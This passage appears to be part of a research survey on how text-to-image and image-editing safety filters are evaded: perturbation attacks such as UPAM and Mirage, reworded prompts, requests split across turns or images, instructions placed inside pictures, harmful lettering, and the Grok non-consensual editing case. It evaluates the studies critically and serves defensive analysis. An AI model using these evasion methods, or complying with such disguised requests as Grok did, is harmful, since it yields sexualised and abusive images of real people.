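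Transfer can also fail almost completely. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied four guard models, which are vision-language models that screen requests. They altered harmless pictures so that a guard model would wrongly flag them. This worked 76% to 86% of the time on the model the pictures were made for, but only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time on the other three. They attribute the drop to the models' different image encoders.

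That experiment measured false alarms, and the results might differ for misses. The researchers also didn't want the attack to transfer, because they imagined a company sabotaging a rival's filter without disturbing its own. An attack might transfer better if the attacker prepared the images on several models at once. Still, the result is good evidence that two image models don't automatically share weaknesses.

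Adversarial training, a common way to harden a classifier, trains it on deliberately misleading examples. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), attacks transfer more easily among classifiers hardened this way, even when their designs differ, but transfer poorly when either classifier is an ordinary one. An operator who hardens two checkers by the same method may therefore accidentally give them shared weaknesses, making each a poorer backup for the other.

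### UPAM: changing only the words

UPAM is a text attack designed to get past a word list and a CLIP-based safety checker at once. Peng, Ke and Liu (2024) trained a language model to reword forbidden requests, treating the filter, the generator and the checker as a single black box that returns either an image or nothing.

The language model is trained in two stages. It first learns to get any picture back, by trying variations and moving toward those that pass. It then learns to make the pictures resemble the target. The second stage tends to undo the first, because a picture that looks more like the target is more likely to be blocked. Peng and colleagues therefore keep the attack close to the boundary between passing and refusal. Well inside the permitted side, the pictures would pass because they were harmless.

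The researchers counted an attack as successful if a picture came back and an automatic matching program picked the original request from 100 captions as the best fit. On a model standing in for OpenAI's first DALL·E, the attack succeeded 38.4% of the time. Removing the first stage cut the rate to 0.2%, because hardly any pictures came back, and removing only the second cut it to 23.3%. With both stages but without the safeguard that stops the second from undoing the first, the rate was 33.8%.

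In their 2024 tests, Peng and colleagues used harmless stand-ins for all the targets. They chose ten everyday things, including boats, pizza and teddy bears, and set up the checks to block them. This avoids producing abusive pictures, but it leaves open whether the results would hold for real harmful content. A checker might recognise pizza more or less reliably than nudity, and a generator may be worse at drawing subjects that its developers removed from the training data.

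The extended study, *Unified Prompt Attack Against Text-to-Image Generation Models* (Peng, Ke and colleagues, 2025), repeated the tests with sexual content as well as the harmless stand-ins. Across three generators, the attack succeeded for 36% to 43% of the sexual requests and 37% to 41% of the harmless ones. The stand-ins were therefore a fair guide to the results for sexual content, at least for this attack and these checks.

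The researchers also tried a new search for each target instead of relying on what the language model had learned from other examples. This raised success on 200 sexual targets to between 66% and 69%, but took about 70 requests per target. In the main test, a version trained first on open models and then with only ten training requests to the target system succeeded 18% to 23% of the time. A limit on requests would therefore have roughly halved the attack's success.

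These rates don't measure how many pictures were harmful. The matching program had to pick the right caption over 99 unrelated ones, so a fairly mild picture on the right subject could pass. Peng and colleagues also tested released models, which they treated as sealed boxes, rather than the companies' live services. A word list is the easiest kind of prompt filter to evade, and a checker like Stable Diffusion's is not a demanding test either. *GenBreak* (2025), another attack that uses a language model to write prompts, reliably got past that checker but left stronger evasion of "industrial-grade filters" to future work.

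UPAM weakens the perplexity filter, a defence that works against older attacks. Peng and colleagues measured perplexities of about 840 to 920 for UPAM's sexual prompts, compared with 2,900 to 3,900 for MMA-Diffusion's. Shi and colleagues, using the same language model, measured 857 for a different set of undisguised harmful prompts. A perplexity filter could not easily separate UPAM's prompts from these, although some of UPAM's still contain odd spellings.

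### Mirage: changing only the picture

Mirage, from October 2026, avoids suspicious text by leaving the text prompt unchanged. The attacker supplies an ordinary-looking picture as an image prompt, perturbed so that its embedding resembles a forbidden target. The generator bases its output on that embedding. The target can be a written description or another picture.

The perturbation is also meant to move the embedding away from concepts that checkers commonly block. This conflicts with its first purpose, so the attack has to balance the two. Shi and colleagues assume that different models arrange related concepts in similar ways, so moving away from a concept in a public encoder's embedding space should also make an unknown checker less likely to block the finished picture. If the checker still blocks the picture, the attack makes small random changes to the image prompt and tries again.

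The researchers protected Stable Diffusion 1.5 with one of three checkers at a time: its built-in CLIP checker, a trained ViT image classifier or NudeNet. They used 100 written targets and 200 picture targets. An attack succeeded if the generated picture passed the checker within 20 tries and was similar enough to the target according to CLIP.

The attack was also tested in three versions, so the effect of transfer can be separated from the effect of repeated tries. The first version only imitated the target, the second also moved away from blocked concepts, and the full attack added repeated tries.

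| Target | Checker | Imitation only | Also avoids blocked concepts | Full attack, with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | CLIP | 40% | 58% | 84% |
| Text | ViT classifier | 18% | 38% | 80% |
| Text | NudeNet | 12% | 34% | 84% |
| Picture | CLIP | 4.5% | 7.5% | 79.5% |
| Picture | ViT classifier | 0.5% | 0.5% | 18% |
| Picture | NudeNet | 2% | 1.5% | 43% |

For text targets, much of the attack's success came from transfer. Moving away from blocked concepts raised the success rate by 18 to 22 points against each of the three checkers, even though they work in different ways, which supports the idea that they share some blind spots. Without any feedback from the checker, the attack succeeded between a third and nearly three-fifths of the time.

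Transfer rarely worked for picture targets. Without repeated tries, the attack succeeded on 15 of 200 targets against the CLIP checker, 3 against NudeNet and 1 against the ViT classifier. Repeated tries raised the success rates to 79.5%, 43% and 18%. Transfer probably worked better for written descriptions because many different pictures can fit a description, and some of them look milder to a checker, while a particular explicit picture allows less variation.

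The experiment can't show whether the small changes between tries mattered, because it has no comparison in which the attacker resubmits the same picture. Diffusion models can give a different result each time, so resubmitting might be enough. A 7.5% chance per try would grow to about 79% over 20 independent tries, almost exactly the rate that Mirage reached against the CLIP checker. Repetition could also explain the other two gains, given how few successes there were to start with.

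The CLIP checker was also less hidden than the other two. Mirage never reads its scores or thresholds, but it moves away from the concepts that Rando and colleagues recovered from that checker. The ViT classifier and NudeNet are therefore better tests of whether the attack works on an unknown checker. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a fully private generator would make it harder to find the similar public encoder that Mirage needs.

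Their definition of success also has a gap, because no independent judge decided whether the pictures were harmful. CLIP similarity shows only that a picture resembles the target. A violent scene without nudity, for instance, would count as having evaded NudeNet, even though NudeNet was right not to flag it. NudeNet blocked 86% of the imitation-only version's pictures for text targets, which suggests that this didn't happen often.

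Of the three checkers, the ViT classifier was the strongest on picture targets for both Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL. On SDXL, Mirage succeeded 28% of the time against it and at least 97% of the time against the other two. On Kandinsky 2.2, however, Mirage beat the ViT classifier 81.5% of the time. A checker's performance with one generator therefore does not reliably predict its performance with another.

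The tests ran Mirage against only one checker at a time, with no prompt filter. A text-only filter would probably pass Mirage's ordinary prompts, but a check on uploaded pictures might block the attack.

Combining the checkers could also make a large difference. For picture targets on Stable Diffusion 1.5, requiring images to pass all three should hold Mirage's success rate to roughly 18% or less, because every success would have to get past the ViT classifier. The rate could be much lower if each checker missed different pictures, or close to 18% if the pictures that fooled the classifier also fooled the other two. The published results give only totals for each checker, so they don't show how many pictures fooled all three.

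### Rewording without a search

Some people get forbidden pictures by rewording their requests, without any calculation. In *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026) sorted these rewordings into five kinds. They report results for the public versions of Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen, with default safety settings. They made 150 attempts with each kind, apparently on each system.

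Success rates ranged from 49% to 74%. The choice of system made little difference, with each system averaging between 58% and 63% across the five kinds of rewording. The kind of rewording mattered more, with averages between 51% and 72% across the four systems. If these figures are right, separately built services have similar weaknesses, which people can exploit with ordinary sentences.

The paper has enough errors that its exact numbers deserve caution. Four of the 20 success rates are impossible with 150 attempts. For example, 62.33% would mean 93.5 successes. The description of the experiment lists Stable Diffusion as the fourth system, but the results table lists Grok. The table also has no row for undisguised requests, so it can't show how much the rewording helped.

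A second test, on Stable Diffusion, is harder to interpret. With four pictures per prompt, the most successful kind of rewording succeeded 67% to 74% of the time, depending on which of three safety checkers the researchers used, and the other kinds succeeded 36% to 63% of the time. Some of the printed averages are wrong, one by 10 points. More importantly, the paper defines success as getting a harmful picture past the checks, but it seems to use the same checkers to decide which pictures are harmful, and a checker can't both pass a picture and flag it. If the three checkers were used only to judge the pictures, this test doesn't measure whether the rewordings can evade them.

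The results on the four hosted systems are more informative, because the pictures passed through whatever checks the companies were running. But the results don't show which check failed, if any did. Rewording a request usually changes the picture too, and the new picture may be a borderline one that the company's policy allows. The prompt filter and the safety checker could then both be applying the policy correctly, and the weakness would be in the policy.

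## How do editing tools accept a harmful request in harmless parts?

UPAM and Mirage each put the harmful aim into a single input, while MMA-Diffusion's inpainting test altered both the text and the picture. An editing tool gives an attacker more inputs to use, because an edit can depend on the typed instruction, the source picture, a reference picture and the user's earlier requests in the conversation. If a service checks these inputs separately, a user can split a forbidden request across them so that none of them states it. Such attacks need only content that people can see, with no hidden perturbation.

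### One edit, several parts

Suppose a service allows pictures of benches and pictures of balloons but forbids any picture of a balloon tied to a bench. Its prompt filter blocks a direct request for one. A user can still ask for a park bench, then for a ribbon on its armrest, then for a balloon at the end of the ribbon. No message mentions both the bench and the balloon, so a filter that checks only the newest message allows all three.

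The user could also make the request in a single message, with a photograph of a bench as the source picture, a photograph of a balloon as the reference, and the text "tie this to the left armrest". The text doesn't mention a balloon, and the service allows both photographs.

More accurate filters would not solve this. The same text is harmless with almost any other reference picture, so a filter that refused it would block many innocent requests. Refusing either photograph would have the same drawback. The checks run separately, and only the editing model receives all the parts together, because it needs them to make the edit.

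The finished picture, though, shows the whole request, a balloon tied to a bench, so a safety checker can examine it all at once. Splitting a request therefore defeats only the checks that run before generation. The user gets the picture only if the safety checker misses it, has no rule against it or isn't running.

### Spreading a request over several edits

In *Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Step by Step Editing*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested the multi-step version on four services that could generate and edit pictures in conversation. They collected harmful requests in nine categories, including hate speech, violence and animal abuse, and kept 150 that all four services refused outright. A language model then broke each request into two innocent-looking steps, in several ways, and the researchers removed faulty results by hand. This left 1,070 two-step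 series, about seven per request.

A series succeeded if the service did not refuse and at least two of three human reviewers judged the picture harmful. The right-hand column below covers 50 randomly chosen requests and apparently counts a request as successful if any of its series succeeded.

| Service | Series that succeeded | Requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 54.8% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 62.3% | 86% |
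| Gemini 1.5 | 32.5% | 62% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27.6% | 60% |

The columns differ because each request had several chances to succeed. If each request had seven independent chances of 27.6%, about 90% of requests would succeed at least once. The figure for Gemini 1.5 Pro is only 60%, which suggests that some requests failed no matter how the researchers split them.

Wang and colleagues compare the right-hand column with five simple persuasion tricks, none of which worked on more than 14% of requests. That comparison favors their attack, since each trick seems to have had one attempt per request. The left-hand column is a fairer comparison, and the attack still has a clear lead there. Their comparison with older attacks is less useful because the 57% they list for SneakyPrompt appears to come from that attack's own tests on DALL·E 2, not from a new test on GPT-4o.

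Only 19.3% of the series used pictures alone. The others involved written slogans, so most of the test measures whether a service will write offensive words rather than draw a harmful scene. Anyone can add slogans to a picture with ordinary software, and a checker that looks for nudity isn't designed to flag lettering. Wang and colleagues reply that a generator makes more vivid pictures, which people are more likely to share, and that their method also works without words. Series that edited pictorial elements instead of letters or words succeeded 72% of the time on GPT-4o and 11% on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

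The researchers also took 50 series that had failed and extended them to between three and five steps. The success rate rose with each added step. They did not resubmit the original two-step versions, so some of the gain may come from trying again.

They attribute this to the services' safeguards, which focused on the current message instead of the whole conversation, and on the request more than the picture it would produce. *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability* (2025) bases an attack on the same weakness in text-to-image services that remember earlier messages. Their text filters typically check only the current message, while the image generator can also use the earlier ones.

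### How much does splitting add?

Chain-of-Jailbreak doesn't show how much splitting raises the success rate for harmful requests in general. Wang and colleagues kept only requests that every service had refused, so the success rate without splitting was 0% by design.

In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared newer systems without that selection. They wrote 781 descriptions of harmful pictures and adapted them to different kinds of request. In one version they requested the picture in plain text, in another they built it up over four turns, and in a third they combined two pictures that each looked harmless. Three AI judges decided whether the results were harmful.

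GPT-5 produced harmful results for 26.4% of the plain requests, 31.3% of the four-turn series and 34.8% of the two-picture combinations. The rates for Gemini 2.5 were 44.0%, 53.9% and 43.5%. Splitting added 10 points at most, and combining pictures added nothing on Gemini. The plain requests were already fairly subtle, which may have limited the gains. Lee and colleagues had placed each harmful element in an ordinary context so that a simple filter would not refuse it.

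By contrast, all eight open models that could edit over several turns produced fewer harmful pictures that way than from a single plain request. For OmniGen2, the rate fell from 55.8% to 17.4%. These models generate pictures whether or not a request is safe, so splitting the request avoided no refusals and gave them more chances to make mistakes.

### Putting the instruction inside the picture

Recent editing models can also follow an instruction that appears in the uploaded picture instead of the text box. *When the Prompt Becomes Visual* (Hou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability in its Vision-Centric Jailbreak Attack. The attacker puts the whole request in the picture and leaves the text box empty, so a prompt filter has nothing to check.

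The researchers built a benchmark of 1,054 pictures with harmful instructions in 15 categories, from violence and privacy violations to forged commercial documents. They report attack success rates on four commercial models of 80.9% for Google's Nano Banana Pro, 70.3% for OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 (70.1% in their abstract), 94.1% for Seedream 4.5, and 97.5% for Qwen-Image-Edit.

"Attack success" here means only that the model did not refuse, so it includes edits that went wrong, such as the lemon with a face or the stick figures riding a horse that some models produced. The open models in the study scored 100% because they had no safeguard that could refuse.

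For this reason, Hou and colleagues also report a high-risk ratio, the share of all requests that produced a valid and clearly harmful edit. An edit is valid if it makes the intended change, and clearly harmful if an AI judge gives it at least 4 on a 5-point scale. The ratio was 70.6% for Nano Banana Pro and 52.0% for GPT Image 1.5. So about a quarter of the requests that GPT Image 1.5 accepted failed to produce what the attacker wanted, or produced only a mild version.

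The judge was Gemini 3 Pro, from the same family as one of the models it judged. Its instructions also told it to consider higher scores for harm to groups or to society. Even so, on a 5% sample of the edited pictures, it rated 75.0% as valid and high-risk, and human reviewers rated 75.1% that way. The totals are probably sound, although the judge and the reviewers often disagreed about individual pictures.

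For about a fifth of the benchmark, the researchers also typed the same instructions as text. Moving the instructions into the picture raised the share that passed from 46.8% to 71.7% on GPT Image 1.5 and from 48.8% to 84.4% on Nano Banana Pro. High-risk edits rose from 42.0% to 54.1% on GPT Image 1.5 and from 44.9% to 71.2% on Nano Banana Pro. Seedream 4.5 and Qwen-Image-Edit already accepted about 90% of the typed requests, and their high-risk edits became slightly rarer when the instructions were in the picture. As with the open models in *UniSAFE*, an indirect request helps the attacker only when the model would refuse the direct one.

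This kind of attack also requires a model that understands the indirect request. Hou and colleagues argue that stronger models are more exposed because weaker ones misread instructions in pictures, but their evidence is inconsistent. They report that about 70% of the attacks on LongCat-Image, an open model, produced harmless results because it did not understand them, yet a table elsewhere in the paper lists the model's high-risk ratio as 80.5%.

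### Do services judge edits mainly by the text?

If they do, that would explain why moving an instruction into a picture helps. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with ordinary edit requests instead of attacks. The researchers paired 660 safe and unsafe pictures with the same nine typed instructions, for 5,940 combinations, and recorded which ones each service accepted.

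Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image blocked 87.1% of the harmful instructions, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini blocked 81.6%. These rates differed by less than half a percentage point between safe and unsafe uploaded pictures. When only the picture was unsafe and the instruction was neutral, such as a request to adjust the brightness, Gemini blocked 24.2% of requests and GPT Image blocked 22.4%.

A service may reasonably agree to brighten a violent photograph, so the low figures are not necessarily failures. The services examine pictures to some extent, especially for sexual content. In the sexual category, the OpenAI model accepted 60.4% of edits to safe pictures but 14.8% of edits to unsafe ones. In the hate category, it accepted slightly more edits to unsafe pictures than to safe ones.

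This test supports the explanation only indirectly, because none of its pictures contained instructions. It does show that these two services usually refused requests with harmful text but usually did not refuse those with harmful pictures, which gives an attacker good reason to keep the text harmless.

### Splitting the instruction between text and picture

In *When the Editing Intent Is Split*, Ye, Fan and colleagues (October 2026) describe the Split-Intent attack, which combines bland text with a visual instruction. The text identifies only a place or object in the source picture, and a second picture shows what should happen there. The researchers tested seven base models, four commercial and three open, on their benchmark of 766 cases in ten risk categories.

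The researchers also gave the commercial models the same 766 edits in two other forms, as complete typed instructions and as visual instructions in the style of Hou and colleagues. The table shows how many requests passed, which Ye and colleagues again call attack success, and how many led to valid, high-risk edits.

| Model | Passed: text | Passed: visual | Passed: split | High-risk: text | High-risk: visual | High-risk: split |
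|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 18.02% | 59.53% | 68.28% | 16.01% | 55.10% | 62.14% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 40.37% | 65.92% | 76.11% | 37.09% | 61.36% | 71.54% |
| Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro | 48.21% | 74.63% | 91.38% | 43.15% | 61.44% | 62.01% |
| Seedream-5.0-Pro | 55.47% | 80.64% | 92.17% | 50.19% | 73.55% | 74.02% |

Most of the increase came from moving the instruction out of the text. On GPT Image 2, this raised the high-risk rate by 39 percentage points, and splitting raised it by another 7. On Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro, splitting raised the share of requests that got through by almost 17 points but the high-risk rate by only about half a point, so nearly all of the gain in "attack success" came from edits that failed or did little harm.

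The high-risk rates are fairly reliable as judgements of the pictures. In a sample of 350 returned edits, the AI judge rated 76.00% as valid and high-risk, and three human reviewers gave that rating to 75.43% on average.

GPT Image 2 is the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0, for which OpenAI describes separate checks on the text, the uploaded pictures and the finished picture. If all three were running during the test, the returned edits passed all of them, including the final check, which covered the whole result. The figures do not describe OpenAI's current service. ChatGPT Images 2.5 has since added its combined analysis, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a card for version 2.6.

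### What the headline rates depend on

Success on GPT Image 2 varied widely by category. The published percentages imply that 482 of the 766 cases concerned medical misinformation, other visual misinformation, altered records or disgusting imagery. These four categories accounted for 398 of the 476 valid, high-risk edits. Only 5 of the 122 requests in the categories for child abuse, non-consensual intimate pictures and hate produced such an edit. If all ten categories counted equally, the high-risk rate would be about 48% instead of 62.14%.

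The mix of cases also affects comparisons between studies. Visual instructions got past Nano Banana Pro 80.9% of the time on Hou and colleagues' benchmark but 65.92% on this one. Ye and colleagues also chose edits they could split, and revised or dropped cases whose parts did not fit together. Their rates therefore apply to harmful edits that suit the attack, which may not be typical of what people request.

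The typed requests were also undisguised. Mustafa and colleagues' results for reworded requests aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a skilled text attack would do better than the 18.02% in the table. A visual or split request therefore probably has a smaller advantage over the best available typed request than over an undisguised one.

All the split rates in the table correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 766, but most of the text and visual rates do not, and this is unexplained. For example, 16.01% would be 122.6 cases. The text and visual rates may be averages of several runs, or some cases may be missing. The jump from text to visual instructions on GPT Image 2 is far too large for this to matter, but the smaller step from visual to split requests is less certain.

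### Passing a refusal without doing harm

When Ye and colleagues repeated the test on GPT Image 2 without the second picture in the split request, 95.82% of requests passed, compared with 68.28% for the full attack. This was the most successful attack by the paper's own measure, but it was nearly useless because the requests showed where to make an edit without specifying the change. Only 8.49% of them led to valid, high-risk edits, apparently when the model inferred a suitable change from the source picture.

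Removing the text instead had a much smaller effect. The pass rate barely changed, at 69.45%, and the high-risk rate fell from 62.14% to 51.57%. The model often inferred the harmful change from the second picture and placed it somewhere plausible without instructions on where to put it.

Together, the source picture and the second picture were enough to produce a harmful result in about half of all cases, even though the second picture did not specify the complete edit. This weakens the claim that no single part reveals the request. A check that understood the second picture as well as the editing model did might have caught many of these requests without reading the text.

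### Is it the splitting or the picture language?

Unlike a typed instruction, the Split-Intent attack divides the request between text and picture, and the picture conveys its part without readable words. To separate the effects of these two factors, Ye and colleagues tested all four combinations on GPT Image 2 using 100 cases, ten from each category.

| How the request was presented | Passed | Valid edits | Valid, high-risk edits |
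|---|---|---|---|
| All in the picture, with readable words | 42% | 30% | 27% |
| All in the picture, without words | 61% | 18% | 8% |
| Split, with readable words in the picture | 47% | 37% | 29% |
| Split, without words in the picture | 57% | 55% | 54% |

Splitting a request into parts but keeping its readable words raised the high-risk rate by only 2 points, and removing the words without splitting the request lowered it by 19 points. Doing both doubled the rate, from 27% to 54%.

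The other columns suggest why. Removing the words helped both split and unsplit requests get past the safeguards, probably because a check can read written words in a picture more easily than it can interpret an image. Splitting made little difference to how many requests passed, but it helped the model carry them out. Without words, the unsplit requests were hard for the model to follow, and only 18% produced a valid edit. Moving part of the instruction into plain text raised that to 55%.

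In this experiment, splitting the request helped mostly by making it clearer to the editing model, whereas in the balloon example, splitting gets the request past the filters.

Even this benefit may be overstated. The unsplit requests without words produced high-risk edits only 8% of the time. In the earlier test, split requests with their text removed did so 51.57% of the time, even though they gave the model less information. The two tests used different samples, but the difference in categories is too small to explain such a gap. The unsplit, wordless pictures were probably just confusing, so comparing split requests with them would make splitting look more effective than it is.

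The researchers also tried six ways of dividing the same information between text and picture, which produced high-risk edits 32% to 54% of the time. The division that avoided a refusal most often, at 65%, produced high-risk edits 47% of the time. The division with the 54% high-risk rate avoided a refusal only 57% of the time, so an operator who ranked the attacks by how often they avoided a refusal would put the most harmful one fourth.

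## Which harmful pictures look harmless to a safety checker?

A split request still produces a single finished picture, which the safety checker can block before it is released. The checker can fail in two ways. It may miss content it was designed to detect, as Stable Diffusion's checker does when a perturbation pushes an explicit picture's score just below a threshold. Or it may work as designed but release the picture because it was not built to detect that kind of harm.

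Better training or a stricter threshold can reduce misjudgements, but neither helps with a harm that the checker doesn't measure. To tell these two failures apart, we can ask whether a careful person with the same picture and the same list of forbidden things would block the picture. If so, the checker made a mistake. If not, the problem is in the list or in how little information the checker receives.

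### Categories the checker leaves out

The simplest case is a harmful picture of a kind the checker doesn't screen for. Stable Diffusion's checker screens only for sexual content. When Rando and colleagues generated violent and gory pictures, it let all of them through, including some that showed violence against children. The checker's special-care concepts don't help, because they only make it stricter about sexual content.

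The checker also had no rule about real people. Anyone could generate a realistic picture of a politician in an invented scene, although OpenAI prohibited such pictures on DALL·E at the time.

Nobody needs an attack to get such pictures, because there is nothing to evade. The hidden list of concepts made the gap worse, because a company that added the checker to its own product could not look up what it covered and might reasonably have assumed that a "safety checker" would stop a picture of a killing. For this reason, Rando and colleagues argued that developers should publish what their checkers cover and where they are known to fail.

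Adding a missing category to a checker is fairly easy when the harm is visible. Q16 and MHSC, the two unfamiliar checkers in the MMA-Diffusion tests, already look for a wider range of disturbing content. Adding categories helps less when the harm comes from the picture's message.

### Words and scenes that are harmless apart

Early image generators produced garbled lettering, but recent ones can write legible signs, posters and whole pages. A picture can therefore be harmful because of its words, or because of how the words and the scene combine. A photograph of a cracked, frozen lake is harmless, and so is a sign that reads "Safe for skating", but a picture of the sign beside the lake could lead someone to skate there and die.

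Liu, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Pragmatic Jailbreak on Text-to-image Models*, tested combinations of scenes and written words on nine image generators. They had GPT-4 write prompts that each described a scene and some words to appear in it. They removed any prompt whose scene or words were harmful alone, then kept the strongest tenth of the rest. This left 1,400 prompts: 500 for hate speech, 400 for physical harm, 300 for fraud and 200 for pornography.

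An attempt counted as successful if another model, GPT-4o, judged the picture harmful. Success rates ranged from 7.4% for Safe Latent Diffusion to 69.1% for OpenDalle, an open model. DALL·E 3's rate was 68.2%, excluding pictures that OpenAI's own checks blocked. Those checks let 76.9% through, so about 52% of all prompts produced a harmful picture.

These rates are rough because GPT-4o agreed with human labels on only 74.3% of 482 pictures. It flagged about a quarter of the pictures that people considered harmless, so a generator that made nothing harmful could still score well above zero.

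Safe Latent Diffusion's low score is also less reassuring than it looks, because Liu and colleagues attribute it mainly to poor spelling, and that protection disappears as generators improve. By their more lenient measure, which accepts partial matches, the model rendered the requested words correctly 3.3% of the time, compared with 50.4% for DALL·E 3.

The researchers then ran three existing checkers on 9,800 pictures from the seven open models. The table shows how often each checker made the right decision, alongside two policies that require no checker.

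| Category | Q16 | MHSC | Nudity classifier | Release everything | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 65.0% | 58.9% | 57.7% | 59.9% | 40.1% |
| Physical harm | 60.9% | 44.8% | 42.9% | 42.5% | 57.5% |
| Fraud | 61.0% | 59.6% | 55.6% | 59.7% | 40.3% |
| Pornography | 62.5% | 64.7% | 65.2% | 62.2% | 37.8% |

No checker beat the better of the two fixed policies by more than about 5 percentage points in any category. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the checkers because they were scored against GPT-4o's verdicts. The share of harmful pictures in the test, 44.7%, equals the average share that GPT-4o judged harmful across those seven models. If about a quarter of those verdicts were wrong, even a perfect checker would have scored nearer 75% than 100%. Q16's 65.0% for hate speech is still weak, but not as weak as it first appears.

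Prompt filters had the same difficulty. Liu and colleagues mixed each harmful prompt with four harmless variants, made by removing or replacing either the scene or the words. A filter that accepted everything would be right 80% of the time, and the best result in any category was 80.3%, from OpenAI's moderation service. Accuracy is a harsh measure here, since a filter that caught every harmful prompt but wrongly blocked a quarter of the harmless ones would also score 80%. Every scene and phrase in the harmful prompts also appeared in a harmless one, so a filter had to detect how the scene and the words related.

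### Pictures that work as documents

A harmful picture can show a harmless scene. For example, a picture of a letter looks ordinary even if the letter is a convincing fraud.

*Reading Between the Pixels* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls an attack that produces such pictures an inscriptive jailbreak. The generator, not the attacker, composes the harmful text, much as a chatbot would answer a forbidden question. This partly answers the objection that anyone can add words to a picture with ordinary software, because the user may not know what to write.

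The researchers took 150 harmful requests from two collections made for testing chatbots and tried them on seven image generators. An attempt succeeded if GPT-4o judged the text in the returned picture to be a harmful answer to the request. Three volunteers reviewed a sample of these judgments and agreed with 92.5% of them. Averaged over the generators, disguised requests succeeded 62.6% of the time on one collection and 68.6% on the other, compared with 29.4% and 23.6% for undisguised requests. Disguised requests succeeded least often on OpenAI's two models, at 42% to 58%, while the rate for HunyuanImage 3.0 reached 91% on the larger collection.

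The success of undisguised requests suggests that models sometimes draw text they would refuse to write. In *TYPO*, Xie, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this by submitting 400 harmful requests to one of Google's Gemini image models twice, asking once for a written answer and once for a picture of the answer as text. In all eight categories of request, the model complied more often when asked for a picture, by 43.8 percentage points on average. The researchers counted even vague answers as compliance, so the results measure how often the model failed to refuse better than they measure harm.

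Their attack, also called TYPO, goes further by disguising the request. They counted it as successful if GPT-5 rated the returned picture at least 4 out of 5 for how severe and usable its harmful content was. The success rate was between 91% and 97% on four commercial generators. On GPT Image 2, undisguised requests never succeeded, while disguised ones succeeded 95% of the time on one collection and 97% on another, and cost less than four cents each. So a service can refuse every undisguised request and still have almost no protection against this attack.

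Xie and colleagues also tested several added checks against their attack on GPT Image 2:

| Check | What it examines | Attacks it let through |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | Prompt | 95% |
| Perplexity filter | Prompt | 96% |
| CLIP-based checker | Picture | 95% |
| Q16 | Picture | 78% |
| Text reader, ordinary lettering | Words in the picture | 9% |
| Text reader, hardest altered lettering | Words in the picture | 81% |

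The text reader extracts the words from the picture and passes them to Llama Guard, a language model that classifies harmful text. Together they caught 91% of the pictures with ordinary lettering, while the CLIP-based checker caught 5% of the attacks. The difference is good evidence that the usual picture checkers fail because they don't read the words.

The text-reading program did much worse when the attackers changed how the lettering looked. Each of the four altered styles got past it more than 60% of the time, although people could still read the words. The check now looks for harmful words, so missing them is an error rather than a gap in what it covers. A better program might therefore catch many of these pictures. Xie and colleagues used a free one from 2020, and GPT-5 understood the same kinds of picture well enough to grade them. However, GPT-5 had the advantage of also seeing the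 attacker's original request.

A checker that can read may still miss harmful text in a picture if its rules and training concern only scenes. LlavaGuard is a vision-language model, so it can process words as well as objects. But when Ying and colleagues added it to Google's Nano Banana Pro, the attack's success rate fell only from 68% to 65%. They attribute this to such checkers being trained mainly on visibly objectionable scenes.

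Ying and colleagues got better results by checking the request. They instructed a language model to work out the intention behind each prompt, and it blocked 64 of 100 attack prompts and only 4 of 200 harmless ones. Some of the 36 attack prompts that got through may not have produced a harmful picture. But an attacker who knew about this guard could have adjusted the prompts to evade it.

### Edits of real people: the Grok case

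An edited photograph of a real person can be abusive even when the same picture of a consenting model or an invented person would be acceptable. The finished picture doesn't show whether the person exists or consented, whereas the harm in a fraudulent letter is present in the picture itself.

On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added a button to the social network X that let people use its chatbot, Grok, to edit pictures, including those other users had posted. Within days, people were using Grok to make sexualised pictures of women and children without their consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised pictures between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children.

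The most detailed official account is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). After investigating, the office found that the companies had broken Canada's privacy law and had launched the editing feature without properly assessing its risks or building strong enough safeguards. It took no position on the exact number of pictures.

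#### Did users evade a filter?

The companies told the investigators that xAI already checked both requests and finished pictures, and that "adversarial users" got around these safeguards with innocent-sounding wording. Some users probably did, but the investigators recorded this explanation without establishing how many of the pictures it accounted for.

Other evidence suggests that Grok allowed many of the edits. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, a news analysis by DeepLearning.AI, Grok typically refused to make nude pictures but complied when users asked it to put people from photographs into revealing clothes. xAI's published policy prohibited showing real people "in a pornographic manner", which doesn't clearly cover a picture of someone in a bikini. Such a picture also falls outside what a nudity checker is meant to block.

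The companies' response also suggests that no rule against these edits had been in force, because they introduced new blocks rather than repairing existing ones. On 8 January, xAI stopped Grok's public account on X from answering requests for sexualised pictures of identifiable people, and six days later it extended the block to the rest of Grok. X eventually blocked all edits that showed real people in revealing clothing.

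The share of Grok's pictures showing people in minimal clothing also fell quickly. AI Forensics, a non-profit, examined more than 20,000 pictures from 25 December to 1 January and found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing. Computer Weekly reports that 81% of those people presented as women. By 13 and 14 January, the share in minimal clothing was close to 10%. The new block can't explain the whole drop, because X also limited image generation through the public account to paying users on 8 January, and users knew by then that regulators were watching.

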